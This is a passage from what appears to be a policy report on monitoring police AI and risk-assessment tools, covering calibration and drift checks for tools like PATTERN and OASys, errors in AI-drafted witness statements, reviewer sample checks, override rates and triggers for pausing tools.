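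To check for a feedback loop, a force needs to record patrol hours by area and separate offences reported by the public from those discovered by officers. If only officer-discovered offences rise where patrols increase, the extra records probably come from the patrols. Data from outside the police also help. Jorgensen and colleagues note that analysts can identify stable hotspots of violence by combining police, hospital and ambulance records.

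### Four measures that still work

An operating body can learn a good deal despite these problems, provided it knows what each measure assumes.

| Measure | What it shows | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Whether people with a predicted risk of 20% reoffend about 20% of the time | The records capture reoffending equally well in every group, and the decision did not change it |
| Discrimination (AUC) | How often a person who reoffended had a higher score than one who did not | The people with known outcomes resemble those without |
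| Drift index | Whether the people a tool scores differ from those in its baseline | Staff record each item the same way as before |
| Leniency comparison | How people whom some decision-makers detain behave when others release them | Cases reach decision-makers more or less at random, and the strict ones would detain everyone the lenient ones would |

Calibration needs checking within each score band and each group, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5 when scores rank no better than guessing and 1.0 when the ranking is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.

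Craik and colleagues found that the ministry's predictor for offences involving indecent images of children had a ranking score of 0.857, which they classed as excellent. (They used Harrell's C-index, a version of AUC that allows for people who return to prison partway through the follow-up.) But it predicted that about 0.8% of men with a sexual offending history would commit such an offence, and 1.5% did, so staff could trust the order of the scores but not the percentages.

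The drift index needs no outcomes, so a delivery team can calculate it every month. The usual version is the population stability index, which comes from credit scoring:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ ÷ bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the share of people in category i at baseline, aᵢ is the share now, and Σ means adding up the results for all categories. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 is a small change and one above 0.25 is a large change.

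The published figures for PATTERN, the US federal prison system's risk tool, are enough to calculate one. The table compares the disciplinary records of people released in 2009–13, whom the Department of Justice used to build the current version, with those of people released in 2019.

| Incident reports in prison | 2009–13 | 2019 | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 60.8% | 0.024 |
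| One | 14.6% | 16.0% | 0.001 |
| Two | 5.6% | 7.8% | 0.007 |
| Three or more | 6.2% | 15.4% | 0.084 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.117 |

The result is just above 0.1, which is high enough to investigate. A likely cause is that the data mostly exclude people who entered prison before September 2006. Anyone in the first group had therefore served about seven years at most, while someone released in 2019 could have served thirteen and had more time to get into trouble. The index doesn't measure whether this made the scores less accurate. It can also miss a change in how often the same kinds of people reoffend, which could be a serious problem.

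The leniency comparison is the only one of the four that recovers any of the outcomes detention hides. Suppose two custody officers each deal with 1,000 similar people, assigned by the rota more or less at random. The strict officer releases 700, of whom 105 reoffend. The lenient one releases 900, of whom 195 reoffend. The lenient officer released 200 more people and had 90 more reoffenders, so about 45% of those extra people reoffended. If the tool predicted 60% for people like these, its prediction was too high.

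The comparison provides no information about the 100 people whom even the lenient officer detained. It also fails if the officers disagree about who is dangerous, not only about how many people to hold. It requires many cases, for the same sample-size reasons that apply to facial recognition.

### PATTERN and its scoring errors

PATTERN is the best-documented example of regular checking, largely because the First Step Act of 2018 requires the US Department of Justice to review and publish its performance every year. It has separate scales for men and women and for general and violent reoffending. Prisoners in the two lower risk levels can earn an extra five days off for every 30 days of approved courses or work, so a scoring mistake can keep someone in prison longer.

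The Bureau of Prisons began using the First Step Act risk assessment tool in January 2020. That autumn, two outside researchers looked at its data and code. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), they found three sets of wrong point values and a wrong cut-off between minimum and low risk for men.

The developers had also made more fundamental mistakes in building the model. They had counted courses that prisoners joined instead of courses they finished, and treated each day of work in prison industries as a separate programme. Correcting the data changed 37 of the 60 possible item weights. In a test on the people then in prison, a provisional corrected version moved 2,337 men from low to medium risk and 2,793 from medium to low. The institute postponed that year's revalidation until it had repaired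 the tool.

The repair took more than a year. The bureau corrected the scoring sheets, reassessed 1,745 people, and then compared the risk levels staff had calculated by hand with those from a computer program. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that more than 20% did not match. Staff had entered only the final risk level in the system, so the bureau had to retrieve paper files to find which items were wrong. It automated the scoring in August 2021, and version 1.3, with new weights, followed in April 2022.

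None of this fixed the differences between racial groups. The department itself acknowledged that the new version would "neither exacerbate nor solve these racial bias issues" (Connecticut Public, 2022). The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) examined 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019. The AUCs were between 0.745 and 0.776, close to those of earlier years, but a regulator who asked only for the AUC would have missed the racial differences in calibration. Over the same period, calibration for Black men had steadily worsened. Among people released in 2014–15, Black and white men with the same general score had reoffended at similar rates. For those released in 2016, Black men were about 2 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score, and by 2019 the gap was over 6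 points. On the violence scale, Black men were about 5 points more likely to be rearrested than white men with the same score.

A scale can also have a good AUC when many of its "high" ratings are wrong. Of the men in the upper two levels of the violence scale, 68% had no new arrest for violence within three years. Of the women later rearrested for violence, 76% had been placed in the lower levels of the women's scale.

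No adjustment can make every measure of fairness equal when groups have different reoffending rates. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of its high-rated members who reoffend, and FNR the share of its reoffenders whom the tool rated low. The false positive rate, meaning the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rated high, is then:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

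For Black men, the general scale has a positive predictive value of 66% and a false negative rate of 23%. If those rates applied to two groups, one in which 50% reoffend and one in which 30% do, the false positive rate would be about 40% in the first and about 17% in the second, even though a high rating would be equally reliable in both. The institute gives priority to the same score meaning the same risk in every group. That is a reasonable choice, but a regulator has to make it openly, because someone who defines fairness differently will reach a different verdict from the same data.

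The reviews so far are also limited to people who left prison before the tool came into use, and the researchers calculated their scores afterwards. The scores therefore could not have affected the outcomes, which makes the figures easier to interpret but leaves the tool's real effects untested. The next group, released in the year to September 2020, would be the first to include people scored before release, though the pandemic would complicate the results. The August 2024 review appears to be the latest that the Bureau of Prisons has published, although the Act requires one every year.

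### The prison and probation tools of England and Wales

In England and Wales, staff use scores from the Offender Assessment System (OASys) when they write court reports, assign cases and decide who gets which programme. Statewatch obtained figures showing 9,420 assessments in one week. The scores may soon matter more. Clinks (2026), a charity that supports voluntary organisations in criminal justice, reports that probation reforms from 1 October 2026 put greater emphasis on allocating resources by risk and need.

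Most of the tools did well in the 2024 revalidation. The general predictor, OGRS3, predicted that about 49% of people would reoffend, and 45% did, which is respectable for a tool built on data about people from early 2002. The predictors for sexual offences did badly. The one for contact offences predicted about half the actual rate, 1.05% against 2.16%, and its ranking score was 0.676, down from 0.763 in research published in 2021. The ministry then worked on replacements, and the policy addendum to *The Actuarial Prediction of Sexual Reoffending* cites these findings among the reasons for changing the predictors.

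OGRS3 was much less accurate for people partway through their supervision. Reoffending becomes less likely the longer someone goes without an offence, but the tool doesn't factor this in. It overpredicted reoffending by 13 to 17 percentage points in the medium, high and very high bands. The ministry had already built tools that take offence-free time into account, but never introduced them because of "operational resource pressures", so monitoring had little effect.

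The combined score for serious reoffending had only a "small" error overall, but a "very large" one among Black people with a full OASys assessment. Their rate of proven serious reoffending was 2.14 percentage points above the prediction. That could mean the tool underestimates their risk, or that police and courts are more likely to detect their offences and convict them. Conviction data alone can't separate the two explanations.

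The ministry's grading scale has a weakness also seen in facial recognition. Any error that isn't statistically significant counts as "well calibrated", however large it is. The indecent images predictor got this grade for Asian, Black and mixed-ethnicity men, although none of them had a proven reoffence of that type. A grade of "not enough data" would have been more accurate.

Like recorded outcomes, the information used to calculate a risk score can be wrong. Prisoners told Statewatch that they had been unable to challenge false information in their files. Revalidation may not find such errors, because a tool can be accurate on average while relying on a false entry about one person. Checking a sample of scores against the original documents would catch some of them.

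### What happened to HART

Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) was one of the first British police tools to assess individuals using machine learning. The force developed it with Cambridge University researchers and introduced it in the mid-2010s. It classified people in custody as being at high, moderate or low risk of offending over the next two years, and a moderate rating could make someone eligible for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution.

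HART was trained on Durham's own records, so someone who reoffended only in another force's area would have counted as not reoffending. Its designers also chose to accept more false high-risk ratings in order to miss fewer serious offenders. They were open about this choice, but it made a simple accuracy figure a poor guide to whether the tool was working as they intended.

Durham stopped using HART in 2020, reportedly because of the resources needed to keep refreshing the model and to meet legal and ethical requirements. A force that buys or builds a risk tool should therefore budget for revalidation from the start, and a regulator can ask to see that budget.

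Other tools were shut down less openly. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026) describes risk models that Avon and Somerset Police and Bristol City Council built from a database covering over 90% of Bristol's population. The police and council shut down two of the models after years of use because the scores were inaccurate and "not fit for operational use". The force said an ethics group reviewed its AI, but a 2023 records request showed the group had never met. The public learned about the scores only through journalists, so it is hard to know how many people they affected.

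### Can monitoring make these tools acceptable?

Some critics think no amount of checking would make individual risk scores acceptable. At a workshop, Jorgensen and colleagues asked 15 police staff, 11 community representatives and four academics to rate 13 uses of AI in policing. All four groups that returned a worksheet on predicting individual risk marked it as unacceptable. They objected to the premise of scoring people in this way, so a better-calibrated tool would not have satisfied them. Participants weren't hostile to prediction in general, since they rated hotspot mapping as medium risk, suitable for specific settings with rigorous checks. The organisers recruited mostly through networks working on racial bias in policing, and the results do not represent the public. The unanimity is still striking because half of the participants worked for the police.

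The history of these tools also gives the critics some practical support. Reviewers reported the overprediction for Black prisoners in 2021, and it was worse in the 2024 report. Better British tools also went unused for years.

The main argument for keeping the tools is that, without them, courts and probation staff would have to decide whom to supervise closely on judgement alone. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) cites research from over 30 countries suggesting that structured tools predict violent reoffending better than unaided professional judgement. A tool also leaves a score that someone can check later. Selective labels affect human decisions just as much, and few organisations test those decisions for bias.

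The same study shows both the value and the limits of better data. It used records on 274,811 people and more than 1,500 variables. Data on behaviour in prison could improve predictions. Data from two police forces added nothing significant, though they covered only 8.7% of the people. Even so, according to the study, nobody can predict with high certainty that a particular person will commit serious violence.

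Others take intermediate positions. Adams Bhatti and Sargeant, in *Algorithms in the Justice System*, see room for such tools if there are proper standards, certification and training, but say nobody is making a concerted effort to provide them. Cardoso wants a regulator with real power, and funding only for forces that can show a tool is effective and lawful. The question is becoming more pressing as experimentation with AI in probation increases. McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026) describe this trend, including proposals to use AI to assess risk and spot early signs of reoffending.

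Much of the disagreement depends on what a high score leads to. If it leads to an offer of housing advice or drug treatment, a false positive does limited harm and most outcomes remain visible, so monitoring can show whether the tool is worth having. The case for monitoring is much weaker when a high score leads to detention. Unless the operating body can compare lenient and strict decision-makers, it will learn only about the people it released, however much more monitoring it does.

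## Checking generated text and the people who rely on it

An operating body can eventually compare a risk score, which is a single number, with what the person did. But a witness statement contains dozens of separate claims, and drafting software can get any of them wrong in several ways. A single error rate would not show how serious these errors are, because one wrong word can put someone in prison and many others make no difference.

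### Four kinds of error

In a pilot at Hertfordshire Constabulary, officers interviewed victims of domestic abuse by video, and a tool called ADA transcribed the audio and drafted the witness statement. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Open University researchers Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), quotes several entries from the pilot's error log. In one draft, the witness described clear weather and an unobstructed view of two people outside a house, none of which the witness had said. Courts in England and Wales consider visibility and obstructions when they judge how reliable an identification is, so the invented details would make the evidence look stronger.

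Some errors are so obvious that nobody would file the report. In Heber City, Utah, report-writing software picked up a Disney film playing near an officer's body camera and wrote that the officer had turned into a frog. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) contrasts this with a report that says a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he reached "toward" it. A tired sergeant could easily miss that error and approve the report.

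| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The text includes something nobody said. | The clear weather in the Hertfordshire draft |
| Omission | The text leaves out something that matters. | A draft that put an assault on "a Sunday morning", when the officer's own statement gave the date |
| Misattribution | The text gives words or actions to the wrong person or source. | The film dialogue in Heber City |
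| Misleading emphasis | Each sentence may be true, but the whole gives the wrong impression. | Hertfordshire drafts that introduced everyone the witness had mentioned and jumbled the order of events |

Omissions are the hardest to find, because someone who reads only the statement sees nothing to question. A pattern of omissions may also have a commercial cause. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, warns that a company selling both report-writing software and other police technology could have an interest in keeping that technology out of reports or making it look good.

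### What the Hertfordshire evaluation measured

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird studied the first version of ADA between December 2024 and March 2025, while the pilot was paused. They interviewed three officers who had used it, along with managers, technical staff and the supplier. They also compared 14 AI-written statements with eight written by officers, using Microsoft's grammar checker and software that classifies writing styles. The statements came from test transcripts and closed cases.

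The AI statements had fewer grammar errors, 3.9 on average against 8.8, but they were harder to read and more often resembled academic prose. Officers noticed words that the witnesses had not used, such as "insidious". A statement is supposed to be in the witness's own words, and a witness who speaks quite differently in court may seem less believable.

None of these measures shows whether a statement is true. For one interview, the officer wrote that a man had knocked the phone out of the witness's hand, while ADA wrote that he had taken it and ended the call. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird rightly treat the difference as important. But they compared the two statements with each other and not with the recording, so their comparison can't show which was correct. Officers make mistakes too, so the officer's version may be wrong. The evaluation gives no factual error rate for officers or for ADA.

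The tool did not save time either. It produced a draft in two or three minutes, but calls were 13% longer, and paperwork took 48 minutes longer in cases that led to an investigation. The evaluators estimated that the tool added an average of 18.5 minutes of work per incident. They had few cases, and officers were still learning to use the tool. A second version was ready for trials when they finished, and language models have improved a great deal since, so these figures are weak evidence about current products. A force that evaluates a current product only on grammar and speed would still have the same gap in its evidence.

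### Why Relins and Birks call for a pause

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) of the University of Leeds argue that the usual safeguards were designed for narrow tools and stop working when a police force uses general-purpose AI. They consider this a more fundamental problem than poor evaluation.

Relins and Birks argue that a narrow tool's accuracy can be measured because the tool has a fixed task with a right answer. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so a tester can count the errors and compare them between groups. A general-purpose model produces open-ended text, which has no agreed standard of correctness. The same fact can be worded in many equally good ways, and a summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. They cite a 2025 study of computer programs written by models, which found that programs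 that passed automated tests were often still unfit for use.

Bias is harder to count for the same reason. A model might describe one ethnic group's behaviour as "aggressive" and the same behaviour in another group as "distressed", and neither word would be a factual error. Asking the model to explain its choice doesn't solve this, because the explanation is also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

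They argue that human review is harder for case summaries than for risk scores. An officer who looks at a risk score can add information the tool didn't have, such as a recent change in the person's life. But software that summarises a case does the officer's own analytical work. To find a mistake in the summary, the officer has to know the right answer already or work it out from the original material. Doing that work means the software has saved little time, but without it nobody has really checked the summary. A force therefore can't have both the full time saving and meaningful oversight.

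Relins and Birks recommend that police forces pause all operational use of general-purpose AI and prefer narrow tools where these can do the job. The pause would last until researchers had developed ways to evaluate the models on particular police tasks and had enough results to show how the models behave. An independent body would decide when these conditions were met, and could later suspend a tool if the evidence no longer held.

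### Does a recording answer the objection?

Some police uses of general-purpose AI are narrow. For example, when a tool turns a recorded interview into a statement, a reviewer can play the recording to check that the statement matches what the witness said.

Relins and Birks argue that a general-purpose model is still general-purpose inside a narrow product, so it tends to invent and to stereotype in every task. That is true of the model, but generated text can be checked without considering which model produced it. Comparing the text with the recording shows whether it contains inventions, misattributions and most kinds of omission. The recording helps less with emphasis, because two competent officers may disagree about what a statement should stress.

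Checking a sample also changes the dilemma about human review. Suppose a force produces 10,000 statements a year and compares 200 of them thoroughly with their recordings. It saves no time on those 200, but it learns whether the tool is good enough to use for the rest. The sample checks don't correct errors in the other statements, however. If 2% of the sample contain a serious error, about 196 of the remaining 9,800 statements probably do as well, so an officer still has to check each statement.

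The reply fails when the source is too large to go through or doesn't exist. An officer who takes over an investigation may ask a chatbot to summarise thousands of documents because nobody has time to read them. The case for a pause is much stronger for work like that. Relins and Birks point out that a routine incident summary becomes important when a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child needs protection. A force that exempts summaries that seem unimportant may therefore exempt some that later matter.

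Testing can continue during a pause. A delivery team can run a tool on recordings from closed cases, as Hertfordshire did, without affecting anyone's prosecution. For statements based on recordings, these tests would produce the kind of evidence that Relins and Birks want before deployment.

### How to check a sample

In November 2025 PROBabLE Futures, the National Police Chiefs' Council and the Home Office held a workshop on how to evaluate language models for policing. Over a day and a half, people from police forces, government, industry and universities discussed four uses and tried out a system for each:

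- translating and transcribing an audio file from a suspect's phone
- transcribing an interview with a vulnerable victim
- summarising body-worn video of a public order incident
- answering questions about a case file for an officer taking over the investigation

*Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, by Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, sets out the participants' views and makes 20 recommendations. It reports no error rates for the four systems, so its findings are informed opinion about how to test the tools and don't show how well they work.

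Participants were wary of the standard measure for transcripts, the word error rate:

Word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

If a tool drops 250 "ums" and "ahs" from a 5,000-word interview, its error rate is 5%. Dropping only the "not" from "I did not hit him" gives an error rate of 0.02%, but changes a denial into a confession. Ogbonna and colleagues therefore recommend closer scrutiny of errors that could do more harm. The following check applies that idea to statements drafted from recordings.

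1. **Draw a random sample from the output log.** Officers shouldn't choose the cases, and the sample should include drafts they rejected. The team can add extra cases with strong accents, background noise, several speakers or a distressed witness, but should report those results separately.
2. **Compare each statement with the recording.** The reviewer marks every claim as supported, unsupported or contradicted, then listens for anything important that is missing. A list of what the prosecution must prove for the offence helps with this. The reviewer should check both the software's draft and the version the witness signed. Errors in the draft show how good the software is, and those that remain in the signed version show how well people corrected it.
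3. **Grade each error by its consequence.** An error is serious if it could change whether police arrest, charge or protect someone. It is moderate if it could send an investigator in the wrong direction, and minor if it affects only style.
4. **Have two people score the sample independently.** At least one should come from outside the force. Workshop participants suggested prosecutors and defence lawyers, among others, and one worried that police evaluators might mark a tool down to protect their jobs. Including some officer-written statements gives the force a human error rate to compare with the tool's.
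5. **Repeat the check after each model change.** In Hertfordshire, the developers fixed several early faults, and new ones appeared that they traced to the fixes. As well as rerunning the old recordings, the team should add new ones, in case the supplier has tuned the tool to the old set.

Comparing the two reviewers' results also gives some idea of what both missed. Suppose they check 200 statements. One finds serious errors in 14 and the other in 12, with eight statements on both lists. After discussion, they agree that all 18 flagged statements contain serious errors. They initially gave the same verdict on 190 of the 200 statements, or 95%, but that rate is high because most statements had no serious error. Both reviewers caught only eight of the 18 that did.

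A method from wildlife counting estimates the true total:

Estimated total = (14 × 12) ÷ 8 = 21

The reviewers together found 18, so they probably missed about three more. This estimate assumes that each reviewer's misses are unrelated to the other's, but both are likely to mishear a mumbled passage, so the real total may well be higher. Even if they had missed nothing, chance alone means the true rate across all the force's statements could be anywhere from about 6% to 14%.

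If each comparison takes an hour, two reviewers need 400 hours for this sample, or more than ten weeks of full-time work. A small force can't do that after every update. Ogbonna and colleagues recommend that PoliceAI help forces evaluate tools together and share test data. Each force would then need only a few dozen of its own recordings for a local check.

### The football match that never happened

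In a dossier on the proposed ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters at Aston Villa in November 2025, West Midlands Police cited disorder at an earlier match. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) explains that this match never took place. Microsoft Copilot had invented the example, which was not based on a recording.

Anyone could have discovered this in minutes from a fixture list. The claim survived because it was plausible, and judging whether a text seems reasonable is different from checking it against evidence. A force needs a stricter rule for factual claims from a chatbot. Nobody should use such a claim until a person has opened an independent source that supports it and recorded the source.

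In June 2026 PoliceAI told forces to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including drafting court statements. Reports differ on how far the instruction went. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* describes an order to forces across England and Wales, but also quotes Alex Murray, the head of PoliceAI, as saying he had intervened in "some cases" to stop a rollout. Forces had begun using commercial tools before anyone had fully assessed them.

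Murray said that technology in the justice system must be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt". Juries apply that standard to a defendant's guilt after hearing all the evidence, and it doesn't translate directly into a test for software. Someone has to decide, for example, how many serious errors per thousand statements PoliceAI would accept, and whether officers' error rate is the right comparison.

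The College of Policing has since made part of the restriction a general rule. Its *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) bars staff from using Copilot to create, review or edit material for the evidential process without specific approval. The course that teaches this takes about ten minutes. The rule is sensible, but it might not have covered the West Midlands dossier, because the force wrote that to inform a decision about a football crowd, not to prosecute anyone. A rule based on consequences would cover both evidential material and documents like the dossier.

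The pause is much narrower than the one Relins and Birks want, and it may be short. Police Professional reports that PoliceAI is developing its own tools to prepare and check case files, with pilots in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027. PoliceAI would then be supplying the kind of tools it has told forces to stop using. Relins and Birks also want the evidence to be judged by a body independent of both the police and suppliers, but PoliceAI is not independent of the police because it is part of the College of Policing.

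### Why a low override rate can mislead

Murray told reporters that all forces have a policy telling staff to check everything Copilot produces. A policy doesn't show whether staff follow it, so a body that operates the tool has to measure the checking as well as the tool.

The usual measure is the override rate, the share of outputs that staff reject or change. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of those that staff catch, and f the share of correct outputs that staff wrongly reject. Then:

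Override rate = (e × c) + (1 − e) × f

Here are two invented forces whose staff never reject a correct output:

| | Good tool, careful staff | Poor tool, careless staff |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are wrong | 2% | 20% |
| Share of wrong outputs that staff catch | 100% | 10% |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong outputs that get through | 0% | 18% |

A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell these forces apart. A high rate is also ambiguous, because staff may be catching real errors or rejecting good advice from a tool they dislike.

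The force also has to check what officers changed in generated text. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird thought a diligent officer might rework half of one ADA draft, mostly to make it sound like the witness. A draft could therefore have an edit rate of 50% even if nobody had corrected a wrong date. Software can compare the draft with the final version, and a reviewer can then sort a sample of the changes into wording, added facts and removed facts.

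Review times help identify the worst failures to check generated text. Most people need about five minutes to read 1,200 words, so an officer who approves a statement of that length in 40 seconds hasn't read it. A long review time doesn't prove that the officer read the statement, since they may have left the screen open while doing something else. Ogbonna and colleagues warn against treating time savings as a sign of success, since staff may be faster only because they have stopped questioning the output.

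### Planting errors to test the reviewers

The most direct way to find out whether staff catch errors is to plant some. The method works for all three families of tool.

| Tool | What counts as an override | What to plant |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | The operator rejects the software's candidate. | A list of similar faces that doesn't include the right person |
| Risk score | Staff choose a different risk band or level of supervision. | A closed case with a conviction that belongs to someone else |
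| Generated text | The officer corrects a fact in the draft. | A changed date, a missing "not" or an invented detail |

Suppose a force plants 40 errors in drafts and its staff catch 12, or 30%. In ordinary work, they correct a factual error in 3% of drafts. If they catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones, about 10% of drafts contain an error (3% ÷ 0.3), and 7% still contain one after review. With only 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 17% to 47%, so the share of drafts with an error before review could be as low as 6%, which is still twice the share that staff correct, or as high as 18%.

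A planted error must never reach a live case, so the delivery team should use closed cases or a separate test queue and keep a list of every error it plants. Staff should know that tests happen but not which documents are tests. The results will be approximate, since an officer who conducted an interview may notice a mistake that a colleague who never met the interviewee would miss. Managers should use the results to improve training and the tool, not to punish officers, because officers who expect punishment will look for ways to recognise the tests.

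### What makes people rely too much on a tool

Experiments suggest that the design of a review task affects how well people do it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), cited by Ogbonna and colleagues, ran a randomised experiment in which people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it. Labelling is simpler than checking a witness statement, but officers under time pressure have at least as much reason to avoid extra work.

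Fluent writing may make the problem worse. Relins and Birks cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 language models. Training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The experiments concerned political persuasion, so they don't show how police officers respond to a case summary, but they give a reason not to assume that a convincing summary is reliable.

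The workshop participants wanted some deliberate friction in police tools. For video summaries, they preferred time-stamped bullet points to a polished narrative, because an officer can check each point against the footage and is less likely to accept a ready-made story. Beck's experiment suggests that friction should make it harder to accept an output without looking, but not harder to reject one. For example, an officer could flag a false sentence with one click and correct it afterwards.

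Ogbonna and colleagues also recommend giving experienced officers priority and having all officers occasionally do the task without the tool to keep the skill. Officers in the Hertfordshire pilot agreed that experience matters, and one said that nobody with less than two years' service should use ADA. But skilled writers gained the least from it, while an officer with dyslexia reported "huge" time savings. A force that restricts a tool to its best statement writers may therefore give it to those who need it least. Testing whether officers catch planted errors would be a fairer way to decide who can use it.

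One Hertfordshire officer was reassured that the witness reads the statement before signing it. This check is useful, but reading an inaccurate statement can also alter the witness's memory. Police Professional's *Should AI be helping police with their inquiries?* describes the "misinformation effect", in which inaccurate information that people encounter after an event changes what they remember. If the software wrongly adds that the weather was clear, a witness who reads this may come to remember it that way and then repeat the error in court, believing it to be true.

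### Disclosure and first drafts in the United States

Checking which parts of a police report AI wrote requires the original draft, and two American states have different rules on keeping it. Utah was the first state to require police to disclose that AI helped to write a report. *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (Utah Legislature, 2025), in force since May 2025, requires the report to carry a disclaimer and its author to certify that they have reviewed it for accuracy. The law doesn't require police to keep the draft, so a defence lawyer can learn that AI wrote part of the report without being able to find out which part.

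California followed in October 2025 with a stricter law. California's *Penal Code section 13663* requires police agencies to:

- name the AI program in the report and state that AI wrote all or part of it
- have the officer sign to confirm that the facts are true
- keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report
- keep a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on

The digital rights group EFF supported the law partly because it believes Axon's Draft One, a leading product, makes it hard to tell which words the software wrote. Agencies now have to keep the first draft, so a regulator could ask for a hundred drafts with their final reports and calculate the edit rate itself.

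The law covers software that drafts reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so an officer who types notes into a general chatbot may fall outside it. The law also doesn't require a record of the software version.

England and Wales have no equivalent statute, but the rules on disclosing evidence to the defence can have a similar effect. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird found that if a case goes to court, the police must disclose that a first transcript exists and provide any amended version, so that both sides can see the changes. They expected at least three extra documents per case, which an officer must list for the Crown Prosecution Service and then redact and supply on request. A force that deletes its drafts to save storage could not comply.

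## Deciding when to investigate, restrict or pause a tool

A sample check might show that 9% of a force's AI-written statements contain a serious error. The force then has to decide whether to keep using the tool while investigating the cause, limit it to simple cases, or switch it off. If it has not planned for this in advance, it will have to decide under pressure, often while people who depend on the tool argue for keeping it.

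The body operating a tool can settle much of this in advance. It needs a way to collect warnings, a scale for grading them, set triggers for action, a named person who can pause the tool, and a deadline for telling the regulator.

### Where warnings come from

Warnings about a tool can come from staff and the public as well as from monitoring. Staff who use it every day may notice a fault before the next scheduled check. Members of the public may complain, and some go to court. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife crime activist, brought a legal case against the Metropolitan Police after live cameras wrongly identified him. He told reporters that officers had detained him for 30 minutes, according to Liberty Investigates.

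Outsiders can also find mistakes that no accuracy log would show. In May 2025 Big Brother Watch obtained Essex Police's equality assessment for live facial recognition under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that experts called the document "incoherent", partly because the force had relied on tests of other software. The force planned to treat groups equally by setting its match threshold at 0.6 or above. Biometric Update reports that this figure came from a test of the NEC system used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, whereas Essex used software from the Israeli company Corsight.

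All these warnings should go to the tool's owner and into a single dated list. Suppose that in one month two officers report odd transcripts, a solicitor complains about a missing sentence, and the weekly test recordings produce different text. Each looks minor alone, but together they suggest that the supplier has changed the model.

### Why the trigger has to come first

Suppose a force's live cameras normally produce one false alert per 100,000 faces, and the force scans 300,000 faces a quarter. It should expect about three false alerts a quarter, but will sometimes get more by chance. The table shows how often the count would reach certain levels.

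| False alerts in a quarter | Probability if nothing has changed | Probability if the error rate has tripled |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 3.4% | 79% |
| 8 or more | 1.2% | 68% |
| 10 or more | 0.1% | 41% |

The force could decide to review the system at seven false alerts and pause it at ten. Eight would also be a sensible trigger for a review, so the force has to choose beforehand. Otherwise, once the count is seven, a manager who wants to keep the cameras running can argue for eight, honestly and with sound statistics. The manager could also switch to another measure, such as whether any of the seven alerts led to an arrest. A regulator who reads the decision later can't tell whether the manager would have set the same rule before seeing the count.

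A fixed trigger starts a review but doesn't decide its outcome, so reviewers can still conclude that a count rose for a harmless reason. People can also act before the trigger is reached, which matters because a serious fault may not affect the count. Fixed triggers can therefore be useful even though, as critics usually object, nobody can foresee every problem.

A single wrongful arrest, an unexplained change in a tool's output or a missed check should be enough to trigger a review, without any statistics. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by CaraComp, a company that sells face-matching software, reports that HMICFRS found police do not always record their facial recognition searches. A force with poor records would never reach a numerical trigger, so if missed checks did not count, the worst-run forces would appear to have the fewest problems.

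### Grading a warning

The grade should depend on how much harm the fault could do, how many people it could affect and whether anyone could undo the damage. Weak evidence of a serious fault can justify a temporary restriction while the force investigates.

A regulator could set out four levels of response. The time limits below are suggestions, and no British rule contains them.

| Level | Example | Response | Who decides | When to tell the regulator |
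|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | An operator rejects a wrong face. | Log it and keep using the tool. | The user | In a yearly return |
| Investigate | False alerts reach the review trigger. | Find the cause within two weeks. | The tool's owner | In a quarterly summary |
| Restrict | A test finds more false matches for one group. | Raise the match threshold, add a second check or limit the tool to serious crimes. | A senior officer outside the delivery team | Within seven days |
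| Pause | A fault contributes to a wrongful arrest, or the restrictions don't control the risk. | Stop producing new outputs. | The owner or the duty deputy, at once | Within 72 hours |

Grading problems only by the harm they have already caused would be a mistake. In December 2025 several police and crime commissioners, who oversee forces locally, acknowledged that there was no evidence that bias in the Police National Database had caused harm in any individual case, but called this "more by luck than design" (Preston, Lowe and colleagues, 2025, *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*). A scale that counted only known harm would have put this national problem at the lowest level.

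The person who can pause the tool needs a deputy for nights and weekends, and both should be able to pause it without asking permission. Only someone more senior should be able to restart it. The force can reverse a mistaken pause after losing some days of work, but a mistaken decision to carry on may put an innocent person in a cell. Pausing a tool that finds missing children or dangerous suspects can also cause serious harm, so restricting it will often be the better first response.

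### What happened with the Police National Database

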